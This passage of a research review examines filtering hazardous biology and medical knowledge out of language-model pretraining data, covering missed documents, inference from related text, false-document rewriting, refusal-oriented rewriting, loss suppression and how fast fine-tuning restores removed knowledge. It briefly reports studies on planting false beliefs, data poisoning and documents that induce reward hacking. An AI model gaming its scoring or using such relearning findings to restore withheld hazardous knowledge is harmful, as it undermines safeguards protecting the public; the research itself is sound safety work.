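where A is the amount of adjacent text that the filter removed, T is the amount of target text it removed, and g is how much a unit of target text teaches about the adjacent subject compared with a unit of adjacent text. In the 1,000-unit example, the filter removed 25 adjacent units and 20 target units. If target text is a third as useful as adjacent text for the adjacent subject, the developer needs about 32 units of new adjacent text. The gap has room for 45, but a proportional refill would supply fewer than two.

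As long as g is no greater than 1, the gap is large enough. The formula also explains how a narrow filter can hurt subjects it does not remove. Suppose the target makes up 3.7% of the corpus, as biology did in the Wikipedia experiment, and the adjacent subjects make up 10%. With the same g, repairing the damage would take adjacent text equal to 1.2% of the corpus, but a proportional refill adds only 0.4%.

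However, the formula treats all adjacent text as interchangeable, and the text left after filtering tends to lack the subjects closest to the target. To restore those subjects, the developer needs documents like the flagged ones that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier approved, but these may also teach the model some of the target knowledge.

When a fact is both useful and dangerous, substitute data can't restore the benefit without the risk. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a different remedy for models that stay on the developer's servers. Their filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about papers on the target subject, but came close to the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A developer could therefore leave the knowledge out of the model and give trusted biologists access to a database that supplies it.

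## How substitute data can teach the removed subject again

A filtered model can still learn some of the target from the text that remains. The filter may have missed some target documents, and the model may be able to work out part of the target from other documents that are harmless in themselves. Substitute data close to the target could make both problems worse. A better classifier would help only with the missed documents.

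### Target documents that the filter missed

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of missed documents in their experiment with English and Spanish children's stories. English stories presumably teach a model very little Spanish, so nearly all of a filtered model's Spanish must come from stories the filter missed. The researchers let a set share of the Spanish stories through a simulated filter and measured the model's loss on new Spanish stories. The loss dropped quickly when the filter missed even a few stories. Missing 1% would leave about 7 million tokens of Spanish, or 1.5% of the remaining text.

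The researchers compared filtering with a method that directs what the model learns from target text into a few parameters, then deletes those parameters after training. When 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, a model trained this way knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. With filtering, the model learns fully from any Spanish text the filter misses, because that text goes through ordinary training. In a wider test, the researchers also varied how many English stories the filter removed by mistake. Filtering matched the other method at removing Spanish only when it caught every Spanish story.

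Spanish is probably easier than most dangerous knowledge to learn from the text that remains after filtering. Every Spanish story teaches the same grammar and common words, while a particular laboratory technique may appear in only a few documents, and a filter could remove all of them.

Rathi and Radford tested classifier errors on medicine. They took the labels from their best token classifier and flipped a random share of them, so that some medical tokens stayed in training and some harmless ones dropped out. If the classifier's accuracy is a and the researchers flip a share r of its labels, then

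error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

With a classifier accuracy of 0.89, flipping a tenth of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to 19%. The researchers judged each filter by its compute slowdown, which is how many times less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. A small increase in errors reduced the slowdown a lot when the error rate was low, and much less when it was already high, so a few extra errors weaken filtering most for developers with good classifiers.

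A classifier's real errors are less evenly spread than random flips. It tends to miss the same kind of document, which could leave one part of the target almost intact while the rest disappears.

When Rathi and Radford lowered the classifier's threshold to catch more medical text, the stricter filters gave a better tradeoff between high medical loss and low non-medical loss in large enough models. Their explanation is that a strict filter removes nearly all of the medical text but leaves some of the harmless text around it, and a large model can learn the harmless subject from what remains. But stricter filters also made the models worse at everything. This suggests filtering substitute data more strictly than the rest of the corpus, since the developer can choose which documents to add.

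The timing of missed text matters too. Leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made the filter about ten times less effective, so a developer can't count on clean text later in training to undo the effect of earlier target text.

A document filter lets target text through even when it classifies every document correctly. In Rathi and Radford's web data, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The document filter removed only 18% of documents, so at least 72% of those remaining contained medical tokens, and at least 23% were more than a tenth medical.

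The published sample answers give some idea of what the models retain. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with document filtering answered contaminated food but named the wrong bacteria. A model trained with masked medical tokens gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as the causes. These are single answers, but they fit the pattern in the medical loss.

### Misses among approved documents

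Documents close to the target are likely to include more misses than general text, even if the classifier is equally accurate on both. There are simply more target documents among them to miss. In this example, all the numbers are invented, including the miss rate of 5%:

| | Documents flagged by keywords | General documents |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| About the target | 300 | 100 |
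| Target documents missed | 15 | 5 |
| Harmless documents approved | 490 | 99,900 |
| Target share of approved documents | 3.0% | 0.005% |

A developer who used 5,000 approved documents as substitutes would bring in about 150 target documents, while using general text would probably bring in none. The true miss rate among flagged documents could be even higher, because harmless and dangerous texts look most alike there. But the documents that a classifier narrowly approves may contain the least useful target knowledge.

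In the only relevant result, which is mildly reassuring, O'Brien and colleagues' model scored about a point and a half lower on the more robust version of WMDP-Bio with approved documents in its annealing mixture than with keyword filtering alone. That difference is within the noise for 868 questions, so the model may have learned a little of the removed subject from the approved documents without the test detecting it.

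A developer could reduce the risk by having a stronger model check the substitute documents a second time. This would take far less compute than checking the whole corpus, since the substitute is usually a small part of it.

### Measuring what the other text teaches

Even if a filter caught every target document, a model could still learn whatever it can infer from related text. Marosi and Antal measured this in chess, where a program can check whether each move is legal. A king under attack is in check, and the player must move the king, capture the attacker or block the attack. The researchers used target thinning, which keeps only a fraction f of the in-check moves in the training loss and leaves the others in the text as context.

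They defined each model's competence, q, as the probability it gave to legal replies to check, divided by the total probability it gave to those replies and to moves that leave the king under attack. They compared models at the same background loss, which is the loss on all moves outside the thinned group. With 10% of the in-check moves kept, a model with 9.7 million parameters reached a competence of 0.70 only after its background loss had fallen by a further 0.40 nats (the unit of loss when using the natural logarithm).

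The size of this setback follows from a simple argument. Take all the training moves that the model treats as relevant to a particular in-check position. The in-check examples among them have weight f, and the ordinary moves have a combined weight w. If the model's prediction is the weighted average of these examples, the odds that it gives to a legal reply are

odds(f) = (f × a + w × b) / (w × c).

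Here a is the share of the in-check examples that would be legal replies in this position, b is the same share for the ordinary moves, and c is the share of ordinary moves that would leave the king under attack. The in-check examples add nothing to the bottom line because, by assumption, none of them would leave the king under attack. Dividing by the odds for a fully trained model, where f = 1, gives (f + t)/(1 + t), with t = w × b/a. In logarithms,

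logit q(f) − logit q(1) = ln[(f + t)/(1 + t)],

where logit q is the logarithm of the odds, ln[q/(1 − q)]. Marosi and Antal call t the corpus support. It is what the rest of the corpus teaches about the skill, measured against what the skill's own examples add.

Setting f to zero gives a way to measure t, because the odds from a model trained without any in-check moves, divided by the odds from a fully trained model, then equal t/(1 + t). These two models are therefore enough to predict the result for any share of in-check moves in between. Another assumption is that, at a given background loss, a model represents positions the same way however many in-check moves it was trained to predict.

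Suppose a fully trained model has a competence of 90% at some position, or odds of 9 to 1. If t is 0.15 and the developer keeps 10% of the examples, the odds are multiplied by (0.1 + 0.15)/1.15 = 0.217, a change of −1.53 in the logit. The new odds are 1.96 to 1, so competence falls to 66%. The table gives the results of the same calculation for other shares and for a much lower corpus support.

| Share of examples kept | Competence if t = 0.15 | Competence if t = 0.014 |
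|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 30% | 78% | 74% |
| 10% | 66% | 50% |
| 3% | 58% | 28% |
| 0% | 54% | 11% |

Marosi and Antal found that corpus support fell from about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 nats, near the start of their range, to 0.014 at 1.85 nats, near the end. The models without in-check training still improved, with their overall odds on legal replies rising by half, but the odds for fully trained models rose fivefold. At the same background loss, corpus support did not depend on model size.

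The share of examples kept is comparable to a filter's miss rate. With a corpus support of 0.15, missing 3% of the examples raises competence only from 54% to 58%. At 0.014, the same misses raise it from 11% to 28%. So as a model improves, missed target text matters more relative to related text. The comparison isn't exact for document filters. Removing whole games that contained checks delayed the skill only 78% to 87% as much as thinning the moves to the same share.

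For chess, the formula closely predicted the results of thinning. The researchers measured average competence over thousands of positions, which changes less than competence at a single position, and adjusted the prediction for this. Across 15 thinned models with 9.7 million parameters, the typical error was 0.039 in the logit, or about 4% in the odds. Leaving corpus support out of the formula raised the error to 0.92, so the other text clearly contributed to the models' competence.

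### Chess models that never saw a check

Thinning leaves the in-check moves in the text, and a model might learn from them. Marosi and Antal therefore also trained models with 9.7 million to 163 million parameters on only the 9% of games without a check. They tested these models on the first check in unseen games and compared them with models trained on all games.

| Measure | Never saw a check | Trained on all games | For comparison |
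|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked legal reply was the move played | 65–68% | 68–71% | 29% for a random legal reply |
| Preferred the legal move on both boards of a pair | 65–78% | 93–97% | 0% for a ranking that ignores the board |
| Probability given to legal moves | 45–52% | 85–91% | |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because it considers only legal replies. The models did not have to rule out illegal ones, and choosing the best of several legal moves is mostly general chess skill. The board pairs are a better test of whether the models understood check. Each pair offers the same two moves, but the move that is legal on one board is illegal on the other. The models that had never seen a check usually got both boards right, and larger models did so more often. They still gave about half of their probability to illegal moves, so they had learned much of the skill but did not use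 it reliably.

Games without checks still follow rules related to check. A player may never move the king onto an attacked square, or move a piece that is shielding the king from attack. To find out how much related king-safety positions teach about check, Marosi and Antal removed them from the training loss. This reduced corpus support by 63%. Removing random groups of positions reduced it by 33% or 19%, close to the share of positions removed.

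If adding related text has the opposite effect to removing it, refilling the corpus with such text would raise corpus support. For the same position, with a full competence of 90% and a support of 0.027 (roughly the value in the range where the researchers ran this test), a model trained without the skill's examples would have a competence of about 19%. Removing the related positions would lower this to 8%, and doubling their contribution would raise it to about 28%. This is an extrapolation, since the researchers only removed related positions.

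Related text may teach only part of the target. Marosi and Antal took a chess model that had never seen a check and gave it 3,072 examples of replies to checks by a knight. In new positions of that kind, the probability it assigned to legal moves rose from 57% to 90%. A knight's check can't be blocked, so the examples included no blocks, and in positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell slightly, from 39% to 35%. Similarly, a filter that misses papers on one technique might leave the model with that technique and little else of the removed subject.

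### Where the formula fits poorly

Marosi and Antal tested six other skills in small models, including closing rings in written chemical formulas, passing when no move is possible in the board game Othello, and matching verbs to their subjects in English. With no fitted parameters, the formula's errors in the logit ranged from 0.26 to 0.80 for five of the skills. The error for the sixth, closing brackets correctly, was 1.71, which means the odds were off by a factor of more than five. Fitting two parameters reduced all six errors to between 0.10 and 0.42, but the formula then describes the results rather than predicting them. The formula underestimated the harm from thinning for three skills that the models could not perform at all without examples of those skills.

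In the chess results, using each position's own corpus support raised the error from 0.039 to 0.20, and a single average value worked better. This is puzzling because the argument applies to each position separately, so each position's own support should work best.

The test closest to factual knowledge used 7-billion-parameter models trained on web text. The researchers kept 30% of the statements of each country's capital in the training loss. The formula's error was 0.14, compared with 0.61 without corpus support. This result doesn't show that the model worked out capitals from related facts, because the masks covered only mentions of a capital within 128 tokens after its country, and part of the support may have come from mentions they missed. A model can infer a rule of chess from other rules, but it mostly has to read the name of a capital somewhere. A dangerous procedure probably includes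 both details that a model can infer and details that it has to read.

### Selectivity

A substitute that improves adjacent knowledge may also improve target knowledge, so the loss on either one alone doesn't show whether the substitute was a good choice. To measure selectivity, researchers compare the target loss of two models at equal retained loss, the loss on whatever the developer wants to keep. The model with the higher target loss is more selective. Researchers usually measure both losses at many points in training, then compare the models where their retained losses match.

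Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer removes medicine and tries two substitutes:

| Substitute and stage of training | Biology loss | Medical loss |
|---|---|---|
| General text, end of training | 3.00 | 3.40 |
| Approved near-target text, 70% of the way | 3.00 | 3.36 |
| Approved near-target text, end of training | 2.88 | 3.25 |

By the end of training, the near-target text has lowered medical loss by 0.15 compared with general text. At equal biology loss, the difference is only 0.04, so most of the extra medical knowledge accompanied better biology knowledge. A developer who needs medical loss above 3.30 would still have to reject the fully trained model, however selective it is.

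The result also depends on which knowledge the developer wants to keep. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the narrow filter removed only biology, while the broad filter also removed the adjacent subjects. The broad filter was more selective when they measured retained loss on general subjects, but the narrow filter was more selective when they measured it on the adjacent subjects.

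Those two filters also provide a rough test of whether near-target text teaches the target subject. Neither model was trained on the biology articles, but the narrowly filtered model was trained on articles about medicine, chemistry and earth science where the broadly filtered one got more general text. The narrowly filtered model had a lower biology loss, so it had learned some biology from those adjacent articles, but the difference was small when measured in compute. An unfiltered model would need about 5% of the full compute to match the narrowly filtered model's biology loss, and about 4% to match the broadly filtered model's. The narrow filter preserved far more of the adjacent subjects, for which the figures were 93% and 33%.

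This is the best available evidence that near-target text can restore a lot of adjacent knowledge and only a little of the target. But a model with 254 million parameters may infer less from related text than a large one would. The model also probably learned some of the biology from biology passages that the filter missed in the medicine articles, and the experiment can't separate that knowledge from what the model inferred.

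### Filtering at larger scale

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The compute slowdown increased with model size for both document and token filtering. We would expect the opposite if larger models are better at learning from scraps and related text.

To calculate it, they trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted medical loss against compute, with both axes on logarithmic scales. They then read off the compute at which an unfiltered model would match each filtered one. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −α, then

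slowdown = (filtered loss / unfiltered loss)^(1/α),

where both losses come from models trained with the same compute. Because α is small, modest differences in loss become large differences in compute. If α were 0.05, for example, the largest models' 30-fold slowdown from document filtering would mean a loss 19% higher, and their 7,000-fold slowdown from token removal a loss 56% higher.

The researchers trained each model on tokens in proportion to its parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size. By that rule, the largest document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. The largest model trained with token removal matched an unfiltered model with about 22 million. The researchers' stated range starts at 61 million, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the models they trained.

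Glarou and Jaggi's document filter raised the loss on medical exam answers by about the same amount at every model size. This looks less favorable than the other finding but is compatible with it, because a constant gap in loss corresponds to a growing slowdown as the unfiltered loss falls. With α at 0.05, a gap of 0.3 corresponds to a 7-fold slowdown when the unfiltered loss is 3.0 and a 10-fold slowdown when it is 2.5.

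Falling corpus support would explain a growing gap. Larger models usually make more progress on the rest of their training data, and Marosi and Antal found that this progress makes a skill's own examples count for more. But a growing gap doesn't mean that the filtered model knows less. They also trained models on web text after removing all the documents they had labelled as astronomy, Rust or Chinese, and tested how often each model correctly predicted tokens that require knowledge of the missing subject:

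| Removed subject | 20 million parameters, filtered | 20 million, unfiltered | 300 million, filtered | 300 million, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 22% | 32% | 33% | 46% |
| Rust | 39% | 59% | 45% | 70% |
| Chinese | 27% | 33% | 34% | 43% |

The gap widened for all three subjects, yet every filtered model also improved with size. The larger model trained without astronomy documents did slightly better on astronomy than the smaller model trained with them. Some of this improvement could come from better use of clues in the test documents, but the result shows why a compute slowdown is an incomplete measure of safety. Misuse depends on what a model can do, and a large filtered model may know more about the removed subject than a small unfiltered one.

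Rathi and Radford themselves warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses. If developers increase training tokens in proportion to parameters, a model ten times larger also reads ten times as much missed text at the same miss rate. Gu and colleagues found that larger models learn rarer facts, and Shilov and colleagues cite data-poisoning research in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. A substitute with a tolerable number of misses for a model with 1.8 billion parameters could therefore have too many for one a hundred times larger.

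## Rewriting the removed documents or training against them

When ordinary text replaces the removed documents, those documents are not used in training. Some researchers have reused them, either by rewriting them or by training the model to predict them badly. Either way, the model learns something about the target, but not what the original documents would have taught it.

### False versions of the removed papers

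O'Brien and colleagues reasoned that if removing hazardous biology makes it hard to restore, replacing it with false biology might make it even harder. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, produce two rewritten versions of the 24,453 papers on hazardous topics that accompany WMDP-Bio.

The subtle version had to look plausible to a non-expert. The prompt instructed Claude to leave common knowledge unchanged, but to replace numbers, technical terms, and the names of organisms, genes and proteins with wrong or invented ones in anything at college level or above. The cruder version kept each paragraph's subject but replaced the hazardous content with high-school facts about the parts of a cell. The sample passage is still about anthrax, but it calls the bacterium a "mitochondrial virus".

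The researchers mixed these documents into the annealing data of models whose training data had been filtered with the keyword list throughout. EleutherAI's model list instead puts this step after annealing, which might give the documents more influence. The original papers contain about 150 million tokens. If the rewritten ones were about as long and each appeared once, they made up 0.3% of the annealing mixture, so ordinary text must still have filled most of the gap left by filtering.

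O'Brien and colleagues present the scores as a chart without printed values, but they do give exact figures for the models they compared against:

| Model | WMDP-Bio, sturdier multiple-choice version | WMDP-Bio, cloze version |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Keyword filter, no false documents | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

The filtered model was already at chance on the cloze test, so the false documents could only have lowered the multiple-choice score. Instead, they raised the target scores more often than they lowered them. The only apparent benefit was that the models relearned the target slightly more slowly, and only on the multiple-choice test. The researchers found no convincing advantage over filtering alone.

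### Why false text might raise the score

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the documents taught the model biology vocabulary, which helped it exploit flaws in the test questions. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced falsehoods too inconsistent for the model to learn. For example, two papers on the same virus could end up with different wrong names for the same protein. This inconsistency could explain why the scores didn't fall, but not why some rose.

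Another possibility is that some true facts survived the rewriting. The subtle version deliberately kept everything below college level, and the sample of the cruder one still correctly names the bacterium that causes anthrax. The following tests could separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Test | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the subject's style | Train on equally many harmless biology papers instead | Target scores rise by a similar amount |
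| Flawed questions | Show the model the answer options without the questions | It guesses better than before |
| Inconsistent falsehoods | Write many documents that all make the same false claims | The model gives those false answers |
| Surviving facts | Search the rewritten papers for answers to the test | Scores rise mainly on questions whose answers survived |

A biological style alone probably doesn't add much to test scores. When the researchers filled the annealing gap with approved near-target documents, the multiple-choice score did not rise, and the 2.3-point rise on the cloze test could be noise.

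Other researchers have planted false claims more successfully by repeating them consistently. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that training on synthetic documents often, but not always, makes a model treat a false claim as true. The documents don't need to look real; the original model rated them as highly synthetic on most subjects.

Consistency takes a lot of text, though. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a typical recipe that plants one false idea, such as bad advice on baking cakes, using 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total. At that rate, planting a separate false claim for each of the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio would take about 25 billion tokens, half of O'Brien and colleagues' annealing stage. A developer might use less text by putting several claims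 in each document, but would still have to keep thousands of claims consistent.

### Rewriting harmful text in a safer form

Rewritten text can also keep the facts and change how it presents them. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did this with harmful web text of many kinds, including harassment, fraud and violence. They scored documents from 0 (safe) to 5 and treated them according to the score:

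- **Scores 1 to 3:** a language model rewrote the text in one of 12 styles, such as a podcast or a classroom lecture, and added context about the harm. A web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child.
- **Scores 4 and 5:** the text became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons. The researchers also turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

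They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations of this data and taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens a model's refusals, and measured how often attempts to get harmful responses succeeded.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All of the original text | 38.8% |
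| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score 0, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues credit the moral lessons with the largest gain, but their figures show a drop of 5.1 points for the moral lessons, 8.5 for the refusals and 10.2 for the rewritten text. The order of the additions could also matter, since the last one had the least room for improvement. Tagging harmful text with a special token during pretraining, then steering the model away from text likely to lead to that token, lowered the rate to 8.4%.

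These results concern how often a model complies with harmful requests, not what it knows. Maini and colleagues wanted to preserve the facts in the text they rewrote, which makes sense for the history of lynching. Preserving the facts would defeat the purpose of knowledge filtering, because a method for making a virus more transmissible is still dangerous when a classroom lecture explains it with a warning.

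*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) keeps the hazardous sentences and puts a special token in front of each. The model then learns to refuse questions about them. The paper reports that this causes far fewer refusals of harmless questions than ordinary refusal training does, and that refusals become more precise as the model's knowledge of the hazardous subject increases. This could suit a developer who keeps the model on its own servers, but refusals offer little protection in an open-weight model that still contains the knowledge.

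### Facts and tendencies

Maini and colleagues found that a model trained only on safe text was easier to misuse, while O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering gave lasting protection against hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the results differ because the filters were meant to prevent different things. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests are tendencies, which a model can show without precise knowledge. A model may even need examples of harmful text to learn what to avoid. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small part of the training data, so a model that never reads those documents has little to learn them from.

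To test this idea, they took two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested them on 250 new requests. On average, the filtered versions resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered ones, but were much easier to manipulate with a prompt containing examples of compliance.

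Studies of other tendencies show that documents can change how a model behaves without demonstrating the behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents that only discussed whether Claude reward hacks, meaning that it games the way its work is scored, could make the model do so more or less often. In 2026, Anthropic reported that synthetic documents consistent with its written principles for Claude helped reduce misbehaviour in tests unlike the training data.

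These results fit the proposal, but other differences between the studies could also explain them. The biology models had 6.9 billion parameters and no instruction training, while Maini and colleagues' models had 1.7 billion and had learned to refuse. The biology study measured exam scores, and Maini and colleagues measured harmful answers. A fairer test would filter both a subject and a tendency from the same training data, then measure both in the same model.

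Training on false text has not worked well against harmful tendencies either. O'Brien and colleagues also trained Maini and colleagues' models on answers that comply with harmful requests but give wrong instructions. This was largely ineffective, and one likely reason is that such answers still teach the model to comply.

For hazardous science, a developer may need to withhold the facts through filtering and also encourage refusal, which reframed text about less dangerous subjects can do. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested Maini and colleagues' methods at different points in pretraining and generally found that starting earlier makes the behaviour more robust to later fine-tuning.

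### Training against the removed text

Glarou and Jaggi used the removed documents without rewriting them. Their method, which they call DETER, works as follows:

1. Remove the most medical documents until they account for 20% of the tokens.
2. Set aside the most medical documents of all, which contain 5% of the tokens.
3. Train normally on the filtered text for 50 steps.
4. Take one suppression step, which raises the model's loss on a batch of the set-aside documents.
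5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the end of pretraining.

The gradient of the loss is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are:

ordinary step: new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient on filtered text

suppression step: new parameters = old parameters + c × η × gradient on removed text

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and c is the suppression strength. Glarou and Jaggi used c = 5 for most models and c = 3 for the largest. One suppression step in every 50 adds about 2% to the computation.

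The model would miss any harmless documents in the set-aside group during normal training and would also learn to predict them badly, so the researchers chose a strict cutoff. On their labelled test documents, 94% of those above the cutoff were medical, but these included only 51% of all the medical documents.

### What suppression costs

The table shows how much the loss on correct exam answers rose compared with an unfiltered model. The last two columns show how much suppression added to the rise from filtering alone.

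| Parameters | General subjects | Biology | Medicine | Biology, added by suppression | Medicine, added by suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +0.10 | +1.01 | +3.94 | +0.52 | +2.55 |
| 224 million | −0.05 | +0.73 | +4.19 | +0.43 | +2.95 |
| 521 million | +0.17 | +0.70 | +4.79 | +0.30 | +3.42 |
| 1.03 billion | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | +0.15 | +2.82 |

The added damage to biology was a fifth of the added damage to medicine in the smallest model and a twentieth in the largest. Part of the final drop in this ratio may come from the gentler setting used for the largest model. The researchers also pretrained each model only once. Loss on general web text was 0.01 to 0.04 higher than with no filtering.

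Results on research papers were less favorable at small scale. In models with 113 million parameters, the loss on biology papers rose about 1.1 times as much as the loss on medical papers. At every size, suppression did more damage in fields close to medicine, such as immunology and neuroscience, than in the rest of biology, so a developer who wants to preserve those fields can't rely on the exam results.

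A high medical loss doesn't show how much knowledge is missing. In the model with 521 million parameters, suppression raised the loss on PubMed articles by 11.1. A model that gave 50,000 possible tokens equal probabilities would have a total loss of only 10.8, so the suppressed model was probably worse than uniform guessing. That would mean it had learned to avoid the right words, rather than just lacking the knowledge to predict them.

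A large rise in medical loss can look like strong removal even when fine-tuning quickly reverses most of it. DETER's optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters, keeps separate running records of past gradients for ordinary and suppression steps. When Glarou and Jaggi used a shared record in the smallest model, the rise in medical loss grew from 0.47 to 10.99, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of medical fine-tuning. The rise in loss on non-medical biology papers also grew, from 0.57 to 25.60, while general loss barely changed.

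### Strength and timing

Glarou and Jaggi varied the suppression strength in three sizes of model to find the trade-off between resistance and general ability. In these runs, they began suppression 60% of the way through pretraining and applied it every 20 steps. Raising the strength at first made medicine much harder to relearn, with little increase in general loss. Beyond some point, general loss kept rising but resistance barely improved. Larger models reached higher maximum resistance and gained more resistance for the same increase in general loss.

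Starting suppression late made medicine harder to relearn but also did more damage to biology. In the 521-million-parameter model, biology loss rose by 1.02 with the late start and by 0.70 when suppression ran from the beginning. The two smaller models showed the same pattern. A late start may do more damage because it leaves less ordinary training to repair it.

The researchers also tried six other suppression objectives in small models. Most of these specified what the model should predict instead, such as equal probabilities for every token or the predictions of a weaker model. Simply raising the loss gave the best trade-off. They argue that specifying a replacement adds assumptions, while ordinary training already supports useful predictions elsewhere. The false biology papers also gave the model something else to predict, but they differ from these objectives in too many ways for this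 result to explain why they failed.

### Choosing between the options

No study has compared all of these approaches on the same model and subject. The table shows what each approach gives the model to learn from and what someone who downloads the model could still find in it.

| Learning signal about the target | Tested on | Main result | Target knowledge left in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (filtering alone) | Hazardous biology, medicine | Less target knowledge | Missed documents and inferences from related text |
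| False text | Hazardous biology | No convincing gain over filtering | The same, plus any facts that survived the rewriting |
| Reframed text | Harmful web text | Fewer harmful answers | Most of the facts in the rewritten documents |
| Marked original text | Dual-use knowledge | More precise refusals | Potentially all of it |
| A penalty for predicting it | Medicine | Slower relearning than with filtering | Uncertain, because high loss can hide knowledge |

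Suppression on top of filtering looks the most promising for an open-weight model that should lack dangerous facts. With both, the model with 1.03 billion parameters took over 20 times as many tokens to relearn medicine as with filtering alone. In the smallest model, suppression made medicine harder to relearn even on unfiltered data, but the trade-off was much better on filtered data, so suppression doesn't replace filtering.

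Suppression also doesn't fill the gap that filtering leaves. It further damages the model's knowledge of biology, so extra biology text might be more useful here than after filtering alone. But that text might also counteract the suppression by teaching the model medical concepts again, and no one has yet tested which effect is larger.

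## How fast the removed knowledge is relearned

In the largest model that Glarou and Jaggi trained, relearning medicine took 20 times as much data with suppression added as with filtering alone, but both amounts were small. With filtering alone, the model needed 0.10 million tokens of PubMed articles (about 75,000 words, roughly the length of a novel) to match the unfiltered model's loss on such articles. With suppression as well, it needed 2.09 million. Shilov and colleagues report a figure more than 800 times higher for filtering alone, so it matters a great deal what each study measured.

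### Four ways to count

Relearning cost is the amount of target data that a filtered model needs to reach a stated level of target performance. The level is usually that of an unfiltered model of the same size. Researchers count the amount in training steps, in tokens, or as one of two ratios:

share of pretraining = fine-tuning tokens / pretraining tokens

share from scratch = tokens the filtered model needs / tokens a new model needs to reach the same level

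Steps are the least useful unit because they differ in size. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, or about 30,000 tokens per step. Each of Shilov and colleagues' steps contained 260,000 tokens of biology. O'Brien and colleagues' test therefore had about 30 times as many steps as Shilov and colleagues' model needed to relearn biology, but fewer than four times as many target tokens. When Marosi and Antal trained chess models with steps a quarter of the size, the models needed 4.3 to 6.6 times as many steps but only 1.1 to 1.65 times as many tokens.

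The table compares the studies that trained each model until it matched the unfiltered one. The last column is based on the assumptions that the unfiltered models read each target document once and that the target was the most medical 5% of Glarou and Jaggi's tokens.

| Model | Target tokens | Share of pretraining | Share from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | about 0.01% |
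| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | 2.09 million | 0.010% | about 0.2% |
| Shilov and colleagues, narrow filter | 85 million | 2.3% | about 62% |
| Shilov and colleagues, broad filter | 92 million | 2.5% | about 67% |

The most likely reason for the huge gap is that the filtered models had to match very different baselines in the two tests. Shilov and colleagues trained and tested on Wikipedia, so their unfiltered model had been trained on thousands of biology articles like those in the test. Glarou and Jaggi trained on educational web pages and tested on journal articles. Their unfiltered model had learned a lot of medicine but had probably been trained on few papers in that style, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning how papers are written.

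Glarou and Jaggi's exam results fit this explanation. They kept fine-tuning their largest models up to 0.08% of pretraining, which is about 16 million tokens for the model with 1.03 billion parameters. By then, the suppressed model had long since matched the unfiltered model on PubMed articles, but it still did worse on medical exam answers than the model with filtering alone. For a developer who cares about what a model can do, 2.09 million tokens is therefore only the amount of fine-tuning needed to match one kind of text, not the amount needed to relearn medicine.

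O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models resisted two passes of fine-tuning on the papers about hazardous topics better than models with any of the other safeguards they compared. Because they fixed the amount of fine-tuning, they did not measure how much is needed to relearn the removed knowledge.

### Filtering compared with unlearning

These studies usually compare filtering with unlearning, and their standard unlearning method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU trains the finished model so that target text produces internal activity in a random direction, while activity on other text stays much the same.

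In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the model that had unlearned biology with RMU recovered it after 13 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the narrow filter. Rathi and Radford compared RMU with filtering at several model sizes. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed fewer tokens than every filtered model, even though it started with a much higher medical loss. Document filtering required 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many and token removal 13 times as many. As models grew, the retraining needed, as a share of pretraining, fell for both filtering and unlearning, but it fell faster for unlearning.

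Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to models they had already filtered, and these needed 1.3 to 1.5 times as many tokens as models with filtering alone. This figure measures what unlearning adds to filtering, so it only seems to contradict the previous result.

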